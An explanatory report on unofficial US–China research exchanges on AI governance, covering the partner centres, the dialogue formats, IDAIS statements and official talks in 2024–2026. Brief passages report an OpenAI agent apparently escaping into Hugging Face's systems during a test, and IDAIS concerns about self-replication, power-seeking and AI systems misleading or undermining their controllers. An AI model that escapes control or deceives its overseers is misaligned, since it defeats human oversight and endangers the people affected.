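# Academic exchange between US and Chinese research centres on international AI governance: how it is set up, and what stops it lasting

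## What these exchanges are and the official relations around them

Since 2019, research centres in the United States and China have held unofficial talks and workshops and written together about how countries should govern artificial intelligence across borders. Scholars, former officials and other experts take part, but they cannot commit a government to anything. They can produce joint statements, shared glossaries, scenarios that both sides have worked through, or sometimes just a clearer idea of what the other side means by a word.

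AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, such as a national rule on testing new models before release. It becomes international when these span countries, as when two governments promise to warn each other if an AI system causes a serious accident.

The case for exchange between Washington and Beijing rests on risks that neither can contain alone. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, groups these risks under headings from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI: misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors; malfunctions of advanced systems; and systemic risks, such as the effect on jobs and on children. Her most worrying example is a malfunction in which an AI system issues a false warning or carries out a cyber operation that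 nobody intended. If the two governments distrust each other, the one affected may mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which takes part in such exchanges, so she has a stake in the view that they are worthwhile.

### The tracks

Diplomats and scholars sort meetings into "tracks" by whom the participants speak for. Track 1 consists of official talks between governments. Track 1.5 includes both officials and non-officials, and the officials usually attend in a private capacity so their remarks do not count as their government's position. Track 2 consists of talks among scholars, former officials and other experts who do not represent their governments.

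A meeting's track is a rough guide to what it can achieve. Only Track 1 meetings can produce commitments that a ministry has to honour. Track 2 participants can try out ideas without embarrassing a government if a proposal goes nowhere. CISS, the Chinese host centre, describes a typical Track 2 meeting in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). More than 30 people met in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, including the CISS director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They used specific scenarios to work on a scheme for sorting AI risks into levels, and discussed what each side means by "loss of control" over an AI system.

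### Who takes part

Exchange between US and Chinese research centres involves think tanks and non-profits as well as university centres. A university centre is part of a university, while a think tank is independent. The Chinese partners tend to be university centres, such as CISS at Tsinghua and Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The American partner is often a think tank or a non-profit, as in Tsinghua's dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. This difference matters in practice because some American rules on foreign money apply to universities but not to think tanks. Some of the best-known exchanges are not partnerships between two centres. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. Concordia AI, which is also regularly involved in exchanges,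 connects the two research communities.

### Why scholars talk when governments do not

Companies, universities and specialist safety groups know most about the newest AI systems, while the state has the power to make policy and manage a national crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Responsibility is also divided within the US government. According to the Asia Society's 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American bodies have something to contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, yet none is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on their release, or conducting diplomacy with China to reduce risk. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but the process is voluntary. China has a similar problem, with many ministries and agencies of its own.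 Scholars therefore do work that officials on both sides are poorly equipped to do, even when those officials are willing to meet.

Scholars can also speak more freely because of their distance from government. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, proposed extending an existing US–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and working out its operational details. He added that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Coming from a negotiator, that remark would have been a concession or a provocation, but a scholar can publish it and see who objects. Concordia AI collected this and other Chinese proposals in its newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), cautioning that such views are not official policy, though they help shape the domestic debate.

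It is hard to establish how much these exchanges shape official relations. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for a revival of Track 1 talks on AI, and in May the two presidents agreed to hold them. Also in May, Xiao asked for a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, and in September the governments agreed to create one. This sequence is consistent with the scholars having influence, but the idea was already circulating widely. Cai Cuihong of Fudan proposed incident reporting and crisis communication in the same week as Xiao. The governments also had their own reasons to act. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Chinese open model helped to contain it.

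Accounts also differ on how well unofficial contact held up once official contact had stopped. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an entry in a student-style essay contest published on China Focus, argues that cooperation on research intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. The Dubai meeting, the thirteenth in its series, gives this some support. Xiao, who takes part in the exchanges, reports that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to engage directly have become "increasingly limited". Both accounts can be true, because a standing dialogue with an established host can keep meeting while ordinary visits and conference papers become rarer.

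### Official talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and did not meet on it again for more than two years. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* wrote that the meeting produced no meaningful progress and that Foreign Ministry bureaucrats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Concordia AI, however, credits the meeting with the understanding Biden and President Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is difficult to say how much the meeting contributed, since the understanding came from the two presidents six months later. An AFP report in The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, noted that little further cooperation followed.

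By 2026 both governments had more reason to talk about AI. Anthropic had withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it, and before the presidents met, analysts listed AI-designed bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as shared concerns. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, saying in general terms that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance (People's Daily, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had a narrower aim. He wanted to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and he expected talks to start within four to eight weeks.

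They took about four months. On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York that included AI. China's Commerce Ministry counted this as a first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later Xi paid a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its "next round" in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and said that it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

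Reports that call the November meeting the first of the new dialogue follow the American presentation. By the Chinese count it was to be the second, and including Geneva would make it the third.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he promised a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents and an exchange of best practices on testing advanced models before release. These aims are much broader than the concern about non-state actors he voiced in May, and closer to what the Chinese scholars had been asking for.

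Before the dialogue could meet, the presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese wording, which was looser. In Xinhua's version, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. They would still have to settle what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. For now it is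 safest to treat the Shenzhen understanding as the American account of what the presidents discussed.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue and were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism. Outside experts were still proposing topics in the last few days. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th or, if they did, what they agreed.

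Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives AI a senior sponsor on each side, but it also puts the subject alongside tariffs and chips, which the two governments often dispute. In September Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November, days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If a dispute like this halts the official talks again, unofficial exchange will be most of what remains, as it was between 2024 and 2026. It will be under the same strain, because participants need visas, employers and funders in the same two countries.

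### Four obstacles

Money is a constraint because exchanges require flights, interpreters and staff time, and a grant from one country to the other can attract scrutiny in either. Getting people into one room is also difficult, which is why Xiao regards online platforms and meetings in third countries as essential. Political sensitivity limits what participants will say and whether they will come at all, since a good-faith technical discussion can cause trouble with regulators or future travel for them or their employers. Language is an obstacle even among people who speak good English, because a term such as "loss of control" may mean different things to the two sides, and two delegations can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means.

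## Choosing a partner institution

The choice of partner largely determines who attends an exchange, how freely they can talk and who hears about it afterwards. Few institutions are available. In China, Tsinghua University houses two of the main centres and the contact address of a national network, and most of the other active centres are in Shanghai. In the United States, university scholars usually take part as individuals, in delegations that a think tank or non-profit organises.

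### The Chinese centres

CISS covers international security broadly, including AI, and has close ties to China's foreign policy establishment. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, according to the biography accompanying Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Its director, Da Wei, spent more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' profile *Da Wei*. CISS and Brookings had held 14 rounds of their dialogue by August 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). CISS also held an online Track 2 dialogue in April 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington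 think tank. CISS (2025) reported that the two sides discussed cooperation and competition in AI and the spread of the technology in developing countries.

For an American partner, the centre's contacts inside China may matter as much as its staff. In January 2026 it brought together nearly 30 scholars from Peking University, Fudan, Tongji, CICIR, the National Defense University and other institutions to discuss AI and international security (CISS, 2026). On 18 May, days after the two presidents had agreed to open talks on AI, it held a smaller seminar on how far the two countries could cooperate. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists participants from the Chinese military's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. American centres would find it hard to invite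 scholars from a military university directly, but CISS can at least tell them how those scholars see the subject.

Tsinghua's other centre is the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which the university approved in April 2020. Its dean, Xue Lan, is a scholar of science policy. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, chairs its academic committee. I-AIIG says its remit is research on global AI governance, including "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in the field. It lists Carnegie Mellon University as a partner, alongside Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich, but does not describe any joint work. One of the vice deans it lists is also deputy director of CISS.

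Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) is newer, having opened on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with support from the city government. Fudan's president, Jin Li, leads it, and a vice president, Chen Zhimin, is executive director, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). Much of its work concerns developing countries. The results it presented after its first year include an index of AI governance in 40 economies and work on a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, according to CGAIG's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Nicholas Dirks, who heads the New York Academy of Sciences, is one of the two co-chairs of its advisory board.

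The centre's best-documented exchange with an American partner took place at Fudan on the afternoon of 10 March 2026. The Safe AI Forum, the US non-profit that convenes IDAIS, organised it with CGAIG and a centre for AI and politics at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Nearly twenty people compared how different countries regulate the most advanced AI, then discussed international agreements. In that second discussion, Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the Safe AI Forum, presented three approaches to verification between China and the United States, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The last session was about future joint work, and CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) reports "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" without naming them.

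Tongji's part in these exchanges depends largely on Lu Chuanying, an associate dean of its school of politics and international relations, who moderated the session on regulation at Fudan. Peking University takes part mainly through individual scholars at meetings that others organise. For example, Qi Haotian, deputy director of its Center for International Security and Peace Studies, went to Geneva with a delegation from CISS.

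### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) can look like the obvious partner because its main job is to deal with foreigners. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain and the United States announced in late 2023 to work on the risks of advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study, gives the fullest account of CnAISDA, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

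Singer and colleagues found that the association's main function was to represent China in international conversations about AI. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. It is a coalition of eight existing bodies: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and an industrial research centre under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues argue that this structure spared the government from choosing a single institution. In the second half of 2024, several groups had apparently been bidding to become China's safety institute, and websites had appeared that purported to represent one. A foreign centre that approached the wrong group that autumn could have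 spent months on a partner with no official standing.

CnAISDA's capacity is more of a problem for a would-be partner. Britain's institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have any staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Geopolitechs, a website on technology policy, described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat. Its relationship to the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues thought this might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, but could not confirm it.

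On 18 July 2026 the association organised a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on how to evaluate advanced AI and set standards for it. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people came, including conference delegates from the United States, and describes the association as "representing China". Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units. In practice, an American centre that works with CnAISDA will mostly be working with Tsinghua. It will also have to consider that one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

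### The American side

In the United States it is easier to name people than centres. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who was at the Dubai meeting, runs a programme on geopolitics, technology and governance at Stanford. He told a Brookings (2025) audience that he is also a scholar there. R. David Edelman directs a project on technology, the economy and national security at MIT and has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Samm Sacks of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center often joins Track 2 dialogues and exchanges with Chinese scholars on AI and data, according to her biography in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2025). That document is the programme of a broader meeting that Da Wei, Xiao Qian and Xue Lan also attended.

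Johns Hopkins and Georgetown both run programmes that cover AI. Johns Hopkins has a joint centre with Nanjing University, and the centre sponsors a programme with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported on one week in which American experts came for discussions on climate change and AI. Georgetown's programme is for students. Zhao (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines*, describes four online meetings with Tsinghua students on subjects that included AI governance, followed by a study tour to Beijing and Hong Kong. Such programmes may train future participants, but a student dialogue is unlikely to produce a proposal that a ministry reads.

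Think tanks and non-profits run the standing expert dialogues. Besides Brookings and Carnegie, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit, has held eight rounds of a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At the latest round, in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry discussed AI, chips and mobile networks off the record. They agreed on recommendations, which the National Committee published in its *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

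### University centre, think tank or go-between

A third kind of partner is the go-between, and the best known is Concordia AI. It is a social enterprise in Beijing, and its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a conference on AI in Singapore. Its staff work on Track 2 dialogues, the United Nations and the international AI summits. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, previously worked with the scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University and became a writer for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Concordia AI has also written joint papers with the Carnegie Endowment and officially advised the 2025 World AI Conference on AI governance, according to the prize essay on China Focus.

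In China, university centres have better access to officials than think tanks do, while in the United States the reverse is true. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main conduits for policy ideas who often advise senior leaders. American think tanks recruit former officials, some of whom return to government. A go-between has less authority with either government, but it knows who is willing to talk and can make introductions that neither side could easily make itself.

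Academic freedom is harder to compare. An American professor can criticise US policy in front of Chinese colleagues without consequences from the university, at least in normal times. Singer and colleagues point out that presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities there stay in line with national objectives. Fudan's president leads its AI governance centre himself, which should help with money and invitations but makes the centre less likely to publish anything embarrassing. Concordia AI, a go-between, depends on the goodwill of both communities and operates under Chinese law, so it has reason to report other people's arguments and make few of its own.

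How quickly two institutions can reach an agreement depends mostly on how many people have to approve it. Two universities setting up a formal partnership will involve lawyers, an international office and, on the American side, a compliance office, which checks foreign money, visitors and contracts against federal rules. A non-profit can arrange a one-day workshop much more quickly. The Safe AI Forum's delegation visited the Fudan centre for an afternoon when the centre was less than eight months old.

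The compliance office has reason to be careful, because some politicians regard academic partnerships as a security problem. At a hearing on 25 June 2026, a speaker warned that the Chinese Communist Party can use apparently beneficial partnerships, including student exchanges, to collect information and identify people to influence (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If a think tank or a go-between is the host, an American scholar can take part as an individual and the university does not have to sign anything with a Chinese institution, though it may still want to know about the trip. This is usually easier for a first exchange. Joint research over several years, with students and shared data, needs a university centre on at least one side and justifies the extra paperwork.

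### Does the scholar speak for the state?

Americans often wonder whether a Chinese scholar is giving a personal opinion or the government's. The China Focus essay calls this a practical consideration, because the doubt limits which joint projects Western researchers will take on. There are grounds for the doubt, since some scholars have official ties. Cai Cuihong, a deputy director of the Fudan centre, is a professor at the university's Institute for International Studies, which Fudan describes on its web page as a "key cooperative research institute" of the foreign ministry. Xue Lan is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the University of Hong Kong. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026).

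The posts Xue holds became a public issue in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to a panel on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was also due to speak. Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny over the panel and pointed out that the science ministry backs the committee Xue chairs. Xue and Zeng both spoke over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

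Xue's answers in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) do not settle the matter. He defended China's approach as a balance between innovation and safety and called the story of a US–China AI race inaccurate. A Chinese diplomat could have said the same. He also said that China's regulatory system "still has weaknesses and problems" and proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards and emergency protocols.

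Other Chinese scholars go further than their government. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. At the same conference two years later, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society spoke to contacts close to the regulators. He reports in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that to them "safety" meant security and control of information, and that the risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. An official message from Yao would probably have been about content that the censors dislike.

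Singer and colleagues likewise think the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and hold a minority view in China. They suspect the government backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions. A scholar can therefore be both sincere and useful to the state, so an American partner does not have to choose between the two descriptions.

The official ties that raise the question are also a reason to choose a partner. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should stay under human control at all times. A scholar with no such position might speak more freely but reach nobody in government. It helps to check whether a scholar says the same thing to Chinese and foreign audiences. Yao does, since he gave his warning in Shanghai. CnAISDA's name differs between the two languages,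 with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### Does anyone in Washington listen?

Chinese scholars also question whether anything said in a meeting with American partners will reach a person with power. The people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but did not believe that the United States would honour an agreement. They often remarked that AI diplomacy has nobody like Henry Kissinger, who had standing on both sides. Graylin largely agrees, writing that the United States lacks the people and structures to carry out a technical arrangement, as well as a domestic coalition that could sustain one.

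One reason, according to the China Focus essay, is that Americans who join Track 2 dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional worlds, with different funders. Brookings and CISS have published a joint glossary of AI terms, for example, but the essay finds no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency. Chinese participants are aware of the problem. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), an episode of CISS's podcast, Xiao and her guests, who included Lu Chuanying of Tongji, discussed whether Track 2 is merely talk.

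Brookings takes a more favourable view of its own dialogue, saying that participants can explore a subject before the governments have fully developed their positions, and so find places where the two might later agree. That is plausible, though Brookings has an obvious interest in saying so. Kahl's background is good evidence for it, since he was under secretary of defense for policy. But he served under President Biden, and a Chinese host in 2026 would want to know which officials he can still reach.

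The Sanders panel showed that Washington is divided over exchanges with Chinese scientists. *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, criticised the senator for including them. Within weeks, Bessent was looking forward to official talks on AI with China. Evidently an official can support talks between governments and still object to exchanges between scholars. An American partner with access to a sympathetic senator may be no help with the Treasury, so a Chinese centre should ask which kind of access a potential partner has.

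### Telling whether a partner can deliver

Repeated meetings are the best sign of a reliable partner. CISS has held fourteen rounds with one partner, which shows that it can find money and participants and get its own side's permission year after year. It also helps if a partner can bring people from outside its own institution, as CISS does with its forums, and publishes the names of speakers and the topics they covered. The Fudan centre did this for the March workshop, and a second meeting would show whether the follow-up actions were real.

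It helps to know who will do the work. A university president lends weight to a centre but will not handle practical matters such as visas. At Fudan the best contact is probably Yao Xu, the secretary-general, who moderated the session on next steps. On the American side much depends on individuals such as Kahl, Edelman and Sacks, and a Chinese partner can reasonably ask who would continue the work if one of them took a government job or lost interest.

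It is a bad sign when a potential partner promises more than it controls. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, notes that DeepSeek was missing when CnAISDA restated the commitments at the 2025 World AI Conference. If a Chinese centre offers to bring in the leading laboratories, the American side should ask which ones have already agreed to take part.

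An American university that signed agreements with CISS, I-AIIG and CnAISDA would be dealing with largely the same group of people at Tsinghua. For a second opinion from China, it would do better to go to Shanghai, although the Pentagon has put Fudan University there on one of its lists of Chinese institutions of concern. An American centre is not ready to promise anything to a Chinese partner until it has spoken to its own compliance office.

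## Choosing a format

Two centres that agree to work together must then choose a format. An afternoon workshop needs only a room and a few people already in town, while an annual dialogue needs staff on both sides and a funder willing to support it for years. The format also affects how easily participants can disown what they said, whether anything is published, and how much a dispute between the two governments can harm the exchange. Established centres mix formats. CISS, for example, takes part in a closed dialogue, several programmes for young scholars and occasional workshops, often with the same people.

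### The closed recurring dialogue

In a closed recurring dialogue, two delegations with fairly stable membership meet at regular intervals and speak off the record. The best-known example on AI is the one between Brookings and CISS, but there is a fuller account of each round of the digital economy dialogue between the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its four-day round in October 2025, Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman, led a Chinese delegation that included both people who study the rules and people with a commercial stake in them. Among its members were several professors, the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits and the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

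The discussion stays private, but the delegations write down what both can accept. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), they asked the two governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in US-China relations. On testing, they thought methods usable in both countries were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. The document lists the delegates by name, so participants cannot easily deny having attended, though they can still deny particular remarks.

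AI was only one of the subjects, and the delegates suggested giving it a separate dialogue centred on commercial uses. They also described Track 2 as often the "only functioning venue" for substantive exchange. They have an interest in thinking so, but this was close to true for AI, because the US and China had held no official talks on it for well over a year.

A dialogue like this usually lapses without an announcement. One round is delayed, then an organiser retires or a funder moves on to something else, and nobody sets a date for the next. The delegates seem to have asked for contact points that would survive changes of government for this reason. Politics can also help a dialogue. On 30 October, while the round was still under way, the two presidents met in South Korea and agreed to postpone several trade measures, which made the recommendations more likely to be considered than a month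 earlier.

### The scientists' meeting with a joint statement

IDAIS brings together computer scientists, a smaller number of governance scholars and some company executives for two to four days, and they sign a statement by name. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with local partners, and there have been five.

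The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The participants released their statement on 31 October, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that helped to hold the meeting, published the text and the names of the 19 signatories in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to make developers submit to independent audits. They also wanted operators to be required to shut down immediately any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but they did not say what the red lines should be.

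The Beijing meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled that gap. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
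- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

To enforce these lines, the signatories proposed that each government register models and training runs above set thresholds. International audits would check whether each country's rules met a common standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the lines. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave most of the hard decisions to regulators, but the list is much more specific than what the same group had produced five months earlier.

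Signing the statement committed nobody to very much. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatures, including two from industry figures who had not voiced major concerns about advanced AI before, Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. It added that the statement has no binding requirements, so their companies had promised nothing. Individual scientists could also still argue for less than they had signed. The Ditchley and Beijing statements both called on developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the Beijing Academy's founding chairman, signed both, but within weeks of the Beijing meeting he was publicly arguing for at least 10 or 15%.

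Where the scientists meet seems to affect who signs. Four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley worked in China. Just over half of the Beijing signatories, 13 in all, worked for Chinese institutions or, like Fu Ying, had held office in China, going by the biographies on the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Only three of the others, Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, taught at American universities at the time. Much of the Western side comes from Canada and Britain, so IDAIS does not suit an American centre that wants a strictly bilateral exchange.

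The scientists met in Venice for three days in early September 2024, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. A notice of the event, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes the subject as enforcement of the Beijing red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to satisfy their own country's authorities that a system would not cross those lines, and an international body could eventually set standards and check how countries applied them. The signatories also asked for agreements on how to respond to an AI emergency and for funding for research on verifying what developers and states say about their systems. On the second day they presented the proposals to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

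The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. Its local partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it finished the day before the World AI Conference opened. The signatories called for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify were being observed, and research into systems that are safe by design. They also wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, which comes close to what the Beijing red line on deception had ruled out 16 months earlier. Concordia AI observed in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories.

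The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four founders attended (photograph in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)). This time the scientists wrote about what people might do with AI. In the full text, on the website of the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)), the signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delay before release, and to write these into a legal compact, because they thought voluntary promises alone would be too weak. For biology,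 their immediate priority was mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said that the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate.

The change of subject probably makes the statement easier for officials to use, because the two governments can agree that terrorists should not have powerful cyber weapons without accusing each other. A month later, Bessent gave a very similar reason for wanting official talks. He may never have seen the London text, since Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos had already made the danger plain.

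Three of the five meetings took place in Europe and two in China. In both Chinese cities the scientists then presented their statement to senior officials and company executives. They have never met in the United States, and apparently have had no comparable session in Washington. This gap is serious because a signed statement is the most public product of any format here and depends on being heard. The interval between meetings has also grown, from five or six months at first to nine or ten. The series relies on the reputations of a few people, such as Bengio and Yao, and would be hard to continue in the same form without them.

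### The single workshop

The Safe AI Forum's afternoon event at Fudan on 10 March 2026 needed little more than one room in the university's Think Tank Building. Speakers from both sides opened the discussions. Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum made recommendations on China's domestic regulation of the most advanced AI. Li Wenlong, a law scholar at Zhejiang University, then compared Chinese and American rules, using cases on authenticating AI-generated content, AI companions and model training. In the session on international agreements, Megan Cansfield and Ben Norman argued that different categories of risk call for different kinds of agreement. Li Hui, of a Shanghai science policy institute, used expert opinion from 2019, 2020 and 2025 to ask how a broader consensus might form.

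CGAIG's account, published four days later, records that the participants discussed the main obstacles to coordination, but not what they thought those obstacles were. Such limited reporting is normal for a workshop. It lets people speak more freely, but outsiders learn mainly that the meeting happened.

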